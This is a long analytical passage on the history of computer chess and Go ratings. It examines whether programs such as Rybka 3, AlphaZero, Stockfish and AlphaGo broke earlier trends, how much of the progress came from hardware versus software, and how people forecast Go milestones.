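AI Impacts looked for jumps in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found none of ten years or more. The largest gain between two year-end leaders was in 2008, when the top rating went from 2,935 to 3,238. The list had risen by about 57 points a year until then, so 303 points amounted to 5.3 years of progress in one year, a jump of just over four years. (The list also gained 196 points in 1985, but that was its second year and there was no earlier trend to compare it with.)

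In 2008 the association moved some of its testing to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and switched from 32-bit to 64-bit software. That year it also added Deep Rybka 3, a new version of the program that already led the list. The average program gained 120 points when the computers changed. If Rybka gained the same amount from the change, the new version accounts for the remaining 183 points of its gain, which would be a jump of about two years' progress.

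CCRL and CEGT didn't change their hardware at that time. Grace still found large gains in archived copies of both lists when Rybka 3 arrived, so the new computers can't be the whole explanation. The gains are smaller in the later figures collected by rebel13.nl. Rybka 3 was 87 points above the previous year's leader on CCRL and 107 above on CEGT with one processor, and 106 and 116 above with several. At 50 points a year, Rybka 3 was only about a year ahead of trend. The archived figures probably differ because both lists have since changed how they calculate ratings; Grace noticed that all the top programs on CEGT fell by around 200 points together in 2012.

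The Swedish ratings are also misleading for the years after 2008. Between 2008 and 2013, the best single-processor rating rose by 118 points on CCRL and 169 on CEGT, while the Swedish record hardly moved, standing at 3,241 in 2013. Grace described chess that year as a large jump followed by no progress. But Houdini, the program that led both CCRL and CEGT from 2011 to 2013, never appears among the Swedish year-end leaders, so the pause may reflect which programs the association tested more than how well computers could play.

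Rybka 3 was a real advance, but probably equal to only one or two years of progress. The four-year figure also includes several years of hardware improvement, which the association introduced all at once even though processors had been getting faster throughout that period. The next section covers how much of the longer trend faster processors explain.

### AlphaZero and neural evaluation

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess. In 100 games against Stockfish 8, then among the strongest conventional programs, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, which equals two years of progress at the usual rate. In Princeton CITP's post, Felten therefore thought AlphaZero might be rated around 3,500, compared with 3,400 for Stockfish.

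Many chess programmers objected to the match conditions. One of Felten's readers complained that DeepMind had switched off Stockfish's tables of openings and endgames and made it spend exactly one minute on every move, though it normally saves time for difficult positions. AlphaZero also ran on Google's specialised chips, which made it hard to say what equal hardware would have been. The reader concluded that AlphaZero should be rated about 2,780. That would be right only if the restrictions had weakened Stockfish by around 700 points, which is hardly believable, and Felten doubted it too. But the restrictions may well account for part of AlphaZero's 100-point lead.

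DeepMind dealt with some of the objections in a longer match, published in 2018. Each side had three hours per game, with no fixed time per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. Its score of 57% is equivalent to a lead of about 50 rating points, or one year of progress.

AlphaZero barely raised the record for playing strength above its trend, even though its method was new. Stockfish contained years of work by people who understood chess, while AlphaZero taught itself within hours and surpassed Stockfish with almost none of that work. Another of Felten's readers thought this difference meant AlphaZero couldn't be just the next step in a linear trend. But a new kind of method can still give results close to what the old methods were about to achieve, especially in a field where the old methods are already very good.

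Volunteers soon rebuilt the approach as an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero, which did well but did not clearly surpass conventional programs. In December 2022 it led the Swedish list with 3,575 points, one more than Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 15, but the margins of error were at least 25 points. The comparison was also not quite equal because Leela ran on a graphics card and the others on an ordinary processor. A newer version of Leela became the first program above 3,600, with 3,610 after 297 games, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The association closed its list at the end of 2023.

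Stockfish 12, released in 2020, kept its conventional search but evaluated positions with a small neural network designed to run quickly on an ordinary processor. On CEGT, the best single-processor rating rose by 125 points that year, the largest annual gain since the series began in 2006. On CCRL it rose by 38. The Swedish list, which had tested Stockfish 11 and 12 on the same hardware by 2022, rated version 12 only 19 points higher, well within the margins of error. Even the CEGT gain was less than three years of progress at the usual rate, and one of those years was expected anyway, so the jump was under two years.

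### Draws and the limit on ratings

By then the top programs were drawing most of their games with each other, which kept their ratings close. If two programs draw nine games in ten and the stronger one wins the rest, it scores 55% and leads by only 35 rating points. It might play better in every respect but still get too few chances to win from the starting position.

Regan states the ceiling argument in terms of draws. A program that can draw at least a share d of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one, scores at least d/2, so no opponent can have a rating more than

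400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

points above it by playing it. Felten's example of a player within 200 points of perfection is the case where d is one half; at nine tenths the limit falls to 35. Nobody can measure d directly because there is no perfect opponent to play. Draws between two strong programs are only a hint, since both may overlook the same things.

Other ways of counting make recent advances look much larger. The developers' *Stockfish 15* release notes rate the program 36 Elo points above Stockfish 14, an expected score of about 55%, but also report that it won nine times as many pairs of games as it lost. In the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, the programmer Ed Schröder recalculated a rating list from decisive games alone. Stockfish 13, which had won 1,157 of these and lost 46, came out at 4,098. These measures can mislead too, because a program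 that won one game in a hundred and drew the others would look invincible. Still, they mean that the small gains of AlphaZero and neural Stockfish are weaker evidence against jumps than the steady progress of earlier decades, when programs had plenty of room to improve.

Whether progress has continued since 2020 depends heavily on the list.

| List | Earlier rating | Later rating | Points per year |
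|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish list | 3,573 (Stockfish 12, end of 2020) | 3,610 (Leela, May 2023) | about 15 |
| CEGT, one processor | 3,585 (Stockfish 14, October 2021) | 3,612 (Stockfish 18, February 2026) | about 6 |
| Top Chess Engine Championship | 3,522 (Stockfish 13, released February 2021) | 3,707 (Stockfish, 2025) | about 45 |
| Pohl's list | 3,811 (Stockfish 16, released June 2023) | 3,905 (Stockfish 19, September 2026) | about 30 |

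The later CEGT rating is from Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, and the championship's ratings are from Chessdom's *New record*. A large part of the difference probably comes from the openings. Pohl starts games from positions that strongly favour White and has each program play both colours. In the 39,000 games of Stockfish 19, White won 36.5%, Black won 0.1% and the rest were draws. A stronger program can gain points by winning with White and drawing with Black. The championship also picks unbalanced openings. If games started from more even positions, the same improvement would mostly lead to more draws.

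In 2018 Felten expected ratings to stop rising within a couple of years, near a limit of 3,600. The Swedish list fits this forecast well, since it rose only a little after 2020 and ended close to 3,600. The ratings of 3,707 and 3,905 don't necessarily refute his forecast, because they come from lists with other starting points. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the same program, Stockfish 18, a rating of 4,093 on a list for one chess variant and 3,829 on a list for another variant that shuffles the starting positions differently.

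Gains within one list are a fairer test. By Felten's figures, Stockfish could gain about 200 more points. On CEGT, its rating rose by 253 points, from 3,359 for Stockfish 9 in 2018 to 3,612 for Stockfish 18 in 2026. If the list's conditions stayed comparable, Felten's limit was at least 50 points too low. He was right that ordinary ratings would flatten, but his timing was off. CEGT's record rose by around 75 points a year between 2018 and 2021, faster than the historical trend, before it slowed sharply.

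People who follow computer chess have proposed other limits. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) argues that chess is a draw and that a program rated about 4,000 could steer any game to that result, but doesn't derive the figure. One of Friedel's readers had extrapolated the rising share of draws around 2010 to a limit of 3,800, and now thinks 3,700 may be closer. The same program's rating can differ by more than 250 points between two lists run by the same group, so none of these numbers means much without a specified list, set of openings and time allowed per game.

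## How much of the progress came from faster computers

Chess programs' ratings may have risen steadily simply because computer chips got faster every year. If so, the smooth curve is weak evidence that new ideas in AI arrive smoothly. A jump could also come from hardware, since a team can get ahead of the trend by using far more chips than anyone else.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared ratings with computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs since 1990. Ten times the computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher in chess and 246 points higher in Go. If chess programs improve by 50 points a year, a team with ten times its rivals' computing power could expect to be nearly five years ahead. Some teams spent heavily on hardware. The cost of chess hardware peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and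 1997 and then fell. In Go it peaked in 2008, when the MoGo team used supercomputers, and again with AlphaGo in 2016.

In the same data, computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. Computers and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a regression on computing power alone also picks up the effect of better software, and these figures can't be read as hardware's share of the progress. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to make use of faster machines. They also measure computing power in chess by the number of positions a program examines per second, which programmers can raise by writing faster code. Grace describes an older calculation with the same weakness, in which each half-move of search that hardware added between 1978 and 1989 was associated with 200 more rating points. Taken at face value,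 it would mean that chess software hardly improved in those eleven years.

The lower figure for Go means that programs with similar computing power often differed by hundreds of points. Some of that variation is probably noise, because the researchers had to infer the programs' ratings from their opponents' ranks and the handicaps they received.

### What a program gains from searching more

A cleaner way to measure the effect of speed is to have a program play a slower copy of itself. Ken Thompson (no relation to the study above), who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, pioneered this in the early 1980s. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes the two Belle experiments. In one, versions that searched between three and eight half-moves ahead each played 20 games against the version that searched one half-move deeper, and an extra half-move added 246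 rating points on average. In the other, every version from four to nine half-moves played every other version 20 times, and the average gain was 217 points. According to Grace, the gain was around 200 points per half-move for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000 and smaller above that. Searching one half-move deeper required about six times the speed, so 200 points per half-move is roughly 77 points per doubling of speed.

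Twenty games are too few to measure such gains well. By Heinz's formula, a 15–5 result is consistent with a true lead of about 40 to 480 points, so Belle's games could not establish that the gains were shrinking. Heinz had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths of 5 to 12 half-moves, with at least 1,050 games in each match. The deeper version won less often and drew more often as both searched further, which established diminishing returns with 95% confidence.

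In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos measured the decline in more detail with Houdini 3, a leading program of the early 2010s, using matches of about 1,000 to 5,000 games each.

| Positions searched per move | Gain from doubling (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 1.0 million to 2.0 million | 93 |
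| 2.0 million to 4.1 million | 79 |
| 4.1 million to 8.2 million | 78 |

Laskos found that, as a rule of thumb, a program searching N positions per move gains about 18,100/(ln N)² points when that number doubles. The gain is 95 points at a million positions and 42 at a billion. These figures come from games between copies of one program, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength. By the time Blass discussed the question in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, the best programs gained almost nothing from a doubling, which fits the high share of draws between them.

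Diminishing returns from faster chips make it harder to credit them alone for the steady rise in chess ratings. If processors doubled in speed at a regular pace and each doubling added fewer points to a given program, ratings should have levelled off. Instead, they kept rising by about 50 points a year, so better software must have made up the difference, partly by getting more out of each increase in speed.

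### Modern programs on old computers

Researchers can also separate hardware from software by estimating how well a modern program would have played on an old machine. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, did this for Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero beat in 2017. He simulated old machines by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could search. He then had it play about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older programs, and matched each search limit to a year's processors. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level, which Hippke put at a rating of 2,850, on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, three years before Kasparov lost to IBM's supercomputer.

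In 2021 Hippke revised the date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, converting between processors using figures for how fast Stockfish itself ran on them instead of general measures of speed. He now estimated that an ordinary 1997 PC running Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level, and he considered this closer to reality. The PC programs of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the better software was worth roughly nine years.

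The speed figures in Hippke's revision seem to fit the original date better, though. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second, so it would have searched about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds per move used for the baseline rating. Stockfish was rated about 2,977 when searching that many positions per move. The date is therefore uncertain by several years. Hippke also kept memory constant, which makes the simulated old machines look stronger, but did not rewrite Stockfish to suit them, which makes them look weaker.

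Stockfish lost little strength at first as Hippke slowed it down. It started at 17.5 million positions per move with a rating of 3,302, and the first halving lowered its rating by 14 points. After seven halvings, when it was searching less than 1% as many positions, it had lost 325 points. The next five halvings lowered its rating by more than a thousand points, including 335 for the last one.

### Why one percentage cannot describe the split

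Christiano wanted to know how much of the progress in chess software was better software in general and how much was adaptation to bigger computers. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed testing an old program against a new one in two ways:

- Run the old program on the hardware of its day, and find how little computing power the new program needs to beat it.
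- Run the new program on modern hardware, and find how much computing power the old program needs to beat it.

Tests on old and modern hardware might give very different answers. In Christiano's invented example, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the modern hardware. The test on old hardware measures how much better programs have become at the job the old program was designed to do, while the test on modern hardware also includes the benefits of adapting to newer machines. For example, modern programs keep large tables of analysed positions in memory and divide their search among many processor cores, which a programmer in 1995 had little reason to plan for.

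Over short periods the two tests give similar results. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. When he slowed Stockfish 13 instead, it matched the older version with about a thirtieth of the computing power, though he played only ten games in that direction. Over longer periods the results differ. Using Hippke's results, Christiano estimated that Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Rebel 6, another mid-1990s program, needed about 800 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to match it when Rebel ran at modern speed. When both ran at modern speed, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest.

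Hippke also tried to divide the rating gains between hardware and software. A good desktop processor was about eight times as fast in 2021 as in 2013, and an eightfold increase in speed closed 189 points of the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. The full gap is 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so he credited computing power with 30 to 50% of the progress.

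But both of those gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure only software progress. The total gain also includes the 189 points from faster processors. If the gains simply add up, hardware's share of the total is 33% using CCRL's figure and 23% using the Stockfish team's.

A different problem appears with Rebel and Stockfish, where the answer depends on which improvement comes first.

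| | Mid-1990s computer | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish | about 2,870 | 3,630 |

Three of these ratings come from Hippke's work with Stockfish 13. The estimate of 2,870 uses Stockfish 8's results at 90,000 positions per move, the number Rebel searched on a 90 MHz Pentium. The gain from Rebel on the old computer to Stockfish on the modern one is 1,215 points, and hardware's share of it depends on which upgrade comes first. Upgrading the computer first adds 274 points, or 23% of the gain. If the program improves first, the new computer adds 760 points, or 63%.

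Stockfish 13 would probably have beaten Stockfish 8 on the old computer, so 63% may be too high, but the order clearly matters a great deal because the faster computer helped Stockfish much more than it helped the other program. Some of the progress came from the combination of hardware and software, and no percentage can fairly assign it to either one. The same problem affects Grace's estimate, based on noisy data, that hardware contributed about half of the progress in both chess and Go. In Go, doubling a program's computing power added around 100 points, with smaller gains as the program got stronger.

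### Predicting strength from computing power

Programs that learn through self-play also use computing power for training, possibly far more than they need to play a game. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, the open-source Go program KataGo ranked as an amateur 5 dan on an online server with one processor core and almost no search, a level that old programs couldn't reach even on large clusters. Counting only the computing power used during play would make this gain look almost entirely like a software improvement, although researchers could not have trained such a network on old machines.

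*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied training directly, using Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Enlarging the board makes the game harder. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. Each pair of versions played 1,024 games, and the best versions also played against a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

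Jones recorded the best rating any version had reached at each amount of training compute. This rating was flat while the programs had too little training to beat random play, then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute until it levelled off at perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's training compute could win roughly two thirds of the games. Each increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. Training and search could also replace each other. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the compute during the game.

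Before running the experiment, Jones didn't know whether strength would rise in jumps as the programs discovered key insights. It rose smoothly, though he cautioned that this might be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

The pattern also holds in at least two other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained more than 2,000 programs on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate part of the board after each move. They found that a player's strength, on the ratio scale that Felten calls ExpElo, grows as a power of its training compute C. The expected result of a game is therefore

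expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + (C_B/C_A)^α)

where α was 0.55 for both games. By their calculation it was about 1.3 in Jones's data. Doubling the compute therefore gives an expected score of 59% in Connect Four and Pentago and 71% in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is different. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out a practical use of such regularities, which is that developers can plan in advance how much compute they need for a desired level of play.

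These experiments hold the algorithm fixed, so they can't predict when someone will invent a better one. They also describe how strength changes with compute, which may be very different from how it changes over time. On Jones's figures, a laboratory that trained a Hex program with 100 times as much compute as anyone before would gain about 1,000 points, as long as perfect play was at least that far above the previous best. The public record would show a large jump even though the laboratory had used no new ideas.

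### Hardware overhang

Stockfish's success on simulated old computers is an example of hardware overhang, where existing computers could support much stronger AI than current algorithms achieve. Hippke estimated the overhang in chess at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. He thought future algorithms would probably bring similar gains on today's hardware.

People who expect a fast takeoff worry that someone could discover a much better algorithm when the computers to run it already exist. Hippke added that an AI may take far more computing power to create than to run, so once it existed, it could quickly be copied onto many slower machines.

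People who expect a gradual takeoff can reply that chess programmers used up their overhang over many years. Christiano estimated that a chess project that travelled back in time with 20 years of software progress could have spent about one-fiftieth as much on compute as the leader. Spread evenly over the 20 years, that is an improvement of about 22% a year, so a project one year ahead would need only about 18% less compute than its rivals. The rivals could make up the difference by buying slightly more hardware.

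The factor of 50 applies only to playing at the level of 1995, though. Christiano acknowledged that software looks far more important for reaching the level of 2015, because old programs basically can't be scaled up that far. He also noted that the saving would have been much larger compared with Deep Blue. His estimate therefore supports the gradual view best if rivals can do the same things as the leading project's AI, but at a higher cost. If the leading AI can do something that its rivals couldn't do with any amount of hardware they could afford, the factor of 50 is a poor guide to the size of its lead.

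The overhang may also be smaller for neural networks. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a simulated 200 MHz Pentium, and a large network might not fit in an old machine's memory. Hippke concluded that if general AI needs specialised chips or a lot of memory, much of the world's existing hardware will be useless to it, and its spread will depend on how quickly manufacturers can build suitable hardware.

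Another commenter on Christiano's post thought chess was a poor guide because people chose to study it for its long, consistent record, and choosing problems that way favours those with slow progress. The commenter argued that in other problems a single paper had cut the computing power required by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano answered that he knew of very few such cases in problems anyone cared about, because researchers had usually made the breakthrough before the problem mattered.

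## Computer Go before AlphaGo

Programmers started on Go about ten years later than on chess, and their Go programs took much longer to challenge strong players. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that Go would be harder than chess for computers because its strategy depends more on judgement. Albert Zobrist's 1968 program, probably the first, could only just beat a beginner, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. By 1978 Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox had a program that beat a 22-kyu player. In March 2012 the Japanese program Zen reached 6 dan on the KGS server, 27 ranks higher, so programs gained about 0.8 ranks a year between 1978 and 2012. Grace puts the rate at about one stone a year for the three decades before 2013.

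The evidence behind these averages is weak. Go programs seldom entered human tournaments, so for decades they had no ratings. Grace's long-run curve therefore relies on estimates by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and by Sensei's Library, a Go wiki. She classes both as "educated guesswork", and Fotland warns that the early data are poor. *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) gave the program's American rank as 13 kyu. Tournament organisers later awarded it an 8-kyu certificate, but the reviewer in the British Go Association's *Many Faces of Go, version 9.0* thought it was weaker than 10 kyu and doubted that such estimates were worth much. Even the date when programs overtook human beginners is uncertain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) says only that it had probably happened by 1987.

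The closest thing to a regular test was the Ing challenge. Until about 2000, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan held a yearly computer tournament whose winner then played talented young players, usually trainee professionals, with a large handicap. The foundation paid a prize the first time a program won at each handicap, then offered a bigger one for the next. Nick Wedd lists the results on computer-go.info:

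| Handicap | Program lost | Program won |
|---|---|---|
| 17 stones | 1989 | 1991 |
| 15 stones | 1991, 1993, 1994 | 1995 |
| 13 stones | | 1995 |
| 11 stones | 1996 | 1997 |
| 9 stones | 1998, 1999, 2000 | never |

Grace describes this progress as a bit under a stone a year, but jumpy. The record went from 17 stones to 13 in 1995, then didn't change for three years. By AI Impacts' rule, the 1995 result isn't a jump, because the previous prize was from 1991 and the four stones had therefore taken four years. The program HandTalk had also come within one game of the 15-stone prize in 1993. Some of the jumpiness comes from the prizes, which went down two stones at a time, and some from the opponents, who ranged from a 16-year-old in 1989 to a nine-year-old and two ten-year-olds in 1995.

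A program's apparent strength also depended on how well its opponent knew it. Wedd treats a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½ ranks, so the 1997 result puts HandTalk at about 6 kyu. The next year Martin Müller, a 5-dan amateur, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won, which by the same rule puts that program below about 24 kyu. The two programs were much closer in strength than that. Wedd warns that someone who plays one program persistently can improve his results by nine stones or more. The young players who faced HandTalk at 13 stones in 1995 had played it only once before, so the Ing results probably overstate the programs' strength.

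### The change of method in 2006

The best programs of the 1990s combined hand-written Go knowledge with searches of local fights. From about 2000 to 2006 they gained little from faster computers, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers adopted from 2006, let programs benefit from more computing power because they can always run more simulations and divide them among many processors.

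At the 2006 Computer Olympiad, Crazy Stone, a Monte Carlo program by the French researcher Rémi Coulom, won on the small 9-by-9 board. But the conventional program GNU Go won the full-sized event, according to the University of Alberta's *AlphaGo* course notes. Two years later, Monte Carlo programs began to beat professionals on the full board when given large handicaps. The last column below uses Wedd's conversions, which also rate a professional 1 dan as slightly stronger than an amateur 6 dan, and a professional 9 dan as equal to an amateur 9 dan.

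| Date | Program | Professional it beat | Handicap | Implied amateur rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones | 1 kyu |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones | 1 dan |
| July 2010 | Zen | Ping-Chiang Chou, 4 dan | 6 stones | 2 dan |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones | 3–4 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones | 5–6 dan |
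| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones | 5–6 dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 4 stones | 5–6 dan |

The change of method to Monte Carlo tree search was not a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition, which does not count catching up to an earlier trend. Starting from HandTalk's 6 kyu in 1997, a trend of one stone a year leads to about 6 dan by August 2008, and a trend of 0.8 stones leads to about 4 dan. Wedd calculated that MoGo played at 1 kyu, while Kim, after losing to it, thought it played at 2 to 3 dan. Both estimates are below the long-run trend. Progress had fallen behind that trend after 1997, and Monte Carlo tree search made up part of the shortfall.

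The answer changes if the trend line covers only the slow years. Nobody measured the rate in that period, but if it was 0.3 stones a year, MoGo would have been five years ahead of the trend at 1 kyu and about 13 years ahead at Kim's estimate. The true gain may also be larger than any of these figures. Wedd notes that Monte Carlo programs are harder to exploit because their play is partly random, so an opponent can't be sure of steering them into a known blunder. Against opponents who had studied both kinds of program, the new ones would have looked much better than the old.

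MoGo's hardware explains less of this than one might expect. MoGo beat Kim on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores, but four months later Crazy Stone played at about the same level on an eight-core PC.

A change of slope fits the record better than a jump. Between August 2008 and March 2012, the ranks in the table rise by about five, or 1.5 a year, compared with roughly one a year in the mid-1990s and very few around 2000. Because the table contains only wins, it somewhat overstates the programs' strength, but KGS ratings rose at a similar pace. In June 2011, the player yoyoma noted in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that Zen had first held a steady 3 dan in August 2010 and was already 5 dan. Part of that gain came from a cluster of six computers and fast games, which according to yoyoma made programs look about one stone stronger. Grace's figure of close to one dan a year for Zen between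 2009 and 2013 includes the start of a much slower period.

### The plateau

When Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012, yoyoma (*Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 2012) asked other players how long computers would take to reach a steady 7 dan. Of the 27 who voted, 22 said less than two years, and one commented that even two years "would be a major slowdown in progress". Reaching a steady 7 dan took three years and ten months.

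The handicap games show the same plateau. Programs could beat top professionals with a four-stone handicap in 2012, and they still needed four stones in March 2015; Cho beat Crazy Stone when he gave it only three. The British Go Association lists a three-stone win for Zen over a "top professional" in June 2013, but computer-go.info gives that opponent only an online rank. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan German amateur, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in an even match in 2014 and beat Zen by the same score in 2015. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote in *Go-bot, go* (2014) that programs had improved dramatically after the first Monte Carlo work but that progress had been slower "over the past few years".

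One likely reason was a weakness in the simulations. Sometimes a player can survive only by finding the single correct move several times in a row. The partly random simulated games usually miss such a sequence, so the program rates its position as winning when a strong human can see that it isn't. Running more such simulations corrects the error slowly. Also, few people were working on the problem. Grace found that individuals or pairs had written most of the programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and that university groups had written most of the others.

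### Neural networks in 2014 and 2015

In December 2014, two groups published neural networks that chose moves by predicting what a strong human would play, without any search. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh trained theirs on professional games, and it beat GNU Go in 86% of games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The other network, by Chris Maddison and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, predicted 55% of human moves and beat GNU Go in 97% of games. But it won only 11% of its games against Pachi, a program weaker than Zen, when Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

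Facebook began work on its own program, darkforest, in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Its developers described it in Tian and Zhu (2015), *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. They trained the network to predict the next three moves instead of one, which made it learn more from each position. It predicted 57% of human moves, only two percentage points more than Maddison's, yet their best version beat the 100,000-simulation Pachi in 73% of games. Going from 11% to 73% against the same opponent is a gain of about 530 Elo points, or more than two amateur dan. Someone who followed prediction accuracy would have seen hardly any progress. (Tian and Zhu suggest that a few moves matter much more than the rest, so a network can match most human moves and still lose the game.)

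The first version of Facebook's Go program went public on KGS at the end of August 2015 and eventually reached around 1 dan. Later versions reached 2 and 3 dan, still without search. When Tian and Zhu added Monte Carlo tree search, the program held 5 dan. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, counts this as a gain of two to three dan within a few months.

Darkforest didn't raise the record, since Zen had already been 6 dan in 2012. Its rapid development is more informative than its playing strength. A very small team took well under a year to roughly match the best programs, whose developers had spent many years reaching that level. It was reasonable to expect the same networks to improve the leading programs too.

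On 28 January 2016 an experimental version called Zen19X, which reportedly used neural networks, became the first program to reach 7 dan on KGS. Other players pointed out that most of its games were against weaker opponents with handicaps, and that it had played only one even game against a 7 dan. Within three days it had also beaten two 7-dan and two 8-dan players, one of them a European professional, although White got no compensation points in the game against the professional. It ran on a single server with about two dozen cores. Brundage says it held the 7-dan rank only briefly. The gain of one rank since March 2012 was still well short of the nearly four ranks that improving by a stone a year would have produced.

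Most of these results came too late to serve as a warning. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in early October 2015, although DeepMind didn't announce the win until 27 January 2016, the day before Zen's promotion. Facebook's programs got their KGS ranks only in late November 2015. In the summer of 2015, the public evidence on neural networks was mainly the two papers from the previous winter.

### What people expected

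In 1997 the New York Times suggested that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat humans at Go, in a passage quoted by Wei, in *Notch one more for computers*. Later forecasts were much shorter, but still differed widely:

| Forecaster | Date | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, author of the Go program Aya | 2011 | Extrapolated the trend in playing strength | Superhuman in four years |
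| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | Personal judgement | A win without a handicap in "maybe ten years" |
| Michael Bowling, a games researcher | 2015 | Personal judgement | Superhuman in at most five years |

Yamashita's forecast was about a year early, counting AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 as the event he had predicted. The trend he extended had stopped within a year or so, and by mid-2015 programs were only a little stronger than in 2012. Brundage treats the forecast as a success for extrapolation but acknowledges that a new calculation would probably have given a later date. Yamashita got the date nearly right because a very large gain at the end made up for a plateau he hadn't expected.

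In mid-2015, programs needed four stones against top professionals, a gap of about three and a half ranks by Wedd's conversion. A careful forecaster could have predicted that programs would close this gap in late 2017 at the pace of 2008 to 2012, around the end of 2018 at one stone a year, or in early 2020 at the average pace since 2008, including the plateau. The pace since 2012 gave no date. The forecast also depended on the unit. Labelle's estimate of 300 Elo points for a professional stone makes the gap about 1,050 points, so a program gaining 230 points a year, the value of one amateur dan on KGS, would also have needed until early 2020.

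The range from late 2017 to 2020 fits Bowling's limit of five years. Coulom, who said he didn't like to make predictions, estimated ten years. That implies progress of about a third of a rank a year, which is slower than the long-run rate but faster than in the two years before he spoke.

The forecaster had some reason to choose an earlier date. Google could put far more people and computers on the problem than Coulom could, and the Maddison paper had shown that DeepMind was interested in Go. Brundage reports that about a year before AlphaGo, experts on game AI agreed at a gathering that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress. But this recollection and Bowling's forecast were both published only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, and people easily remember the forecasts that turned out well. Nothing published by mid-2015 suggested that a program would beat a professional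 without a handicap within months.

After AlphaGo's victory, many people repeated the claim that experts had expected it to take another decade. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, for example, stated that forecasters had put such a win "at least a decade away", but named none of them. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and he names one expert, Coulom, for this view.

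Expectations seem to have followed the recent pace of progress. While programs were gaining more than a rank a year, Yamashita forecast superhuman play in four years, and most of yoyoma's voters expected 7 dan within two. After two years of little progress, Coulom's forecast was ten years. The voters were too optimistic and Coulom was too pessimistic. The surprise in January 2016 is therefore good evidence that people had expected the plateau to continue, but weak evidence of how far AlphaGo was above the trend of the previous three decades.

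## How large the AlphaGo jump was

Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength" (quoted by Brundage). Yudkowsky wrote on the day of the announcement that the win broke the trend in computer Go by at least a decade. He cited the DeepMind paper, but it only mentions a belief that such a win was a decade away, which describes expectations rather than the trend. DeepMind's researchers rated every version of AlphaGo and the best earlier programs on one scale, so AlphaGo can be compared with the trend directly.

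| Program | Date | Chips used in play | Rating | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 5 | Tested in 2015 | 8 CPUs | 1,888 | 6 dan on KGS |
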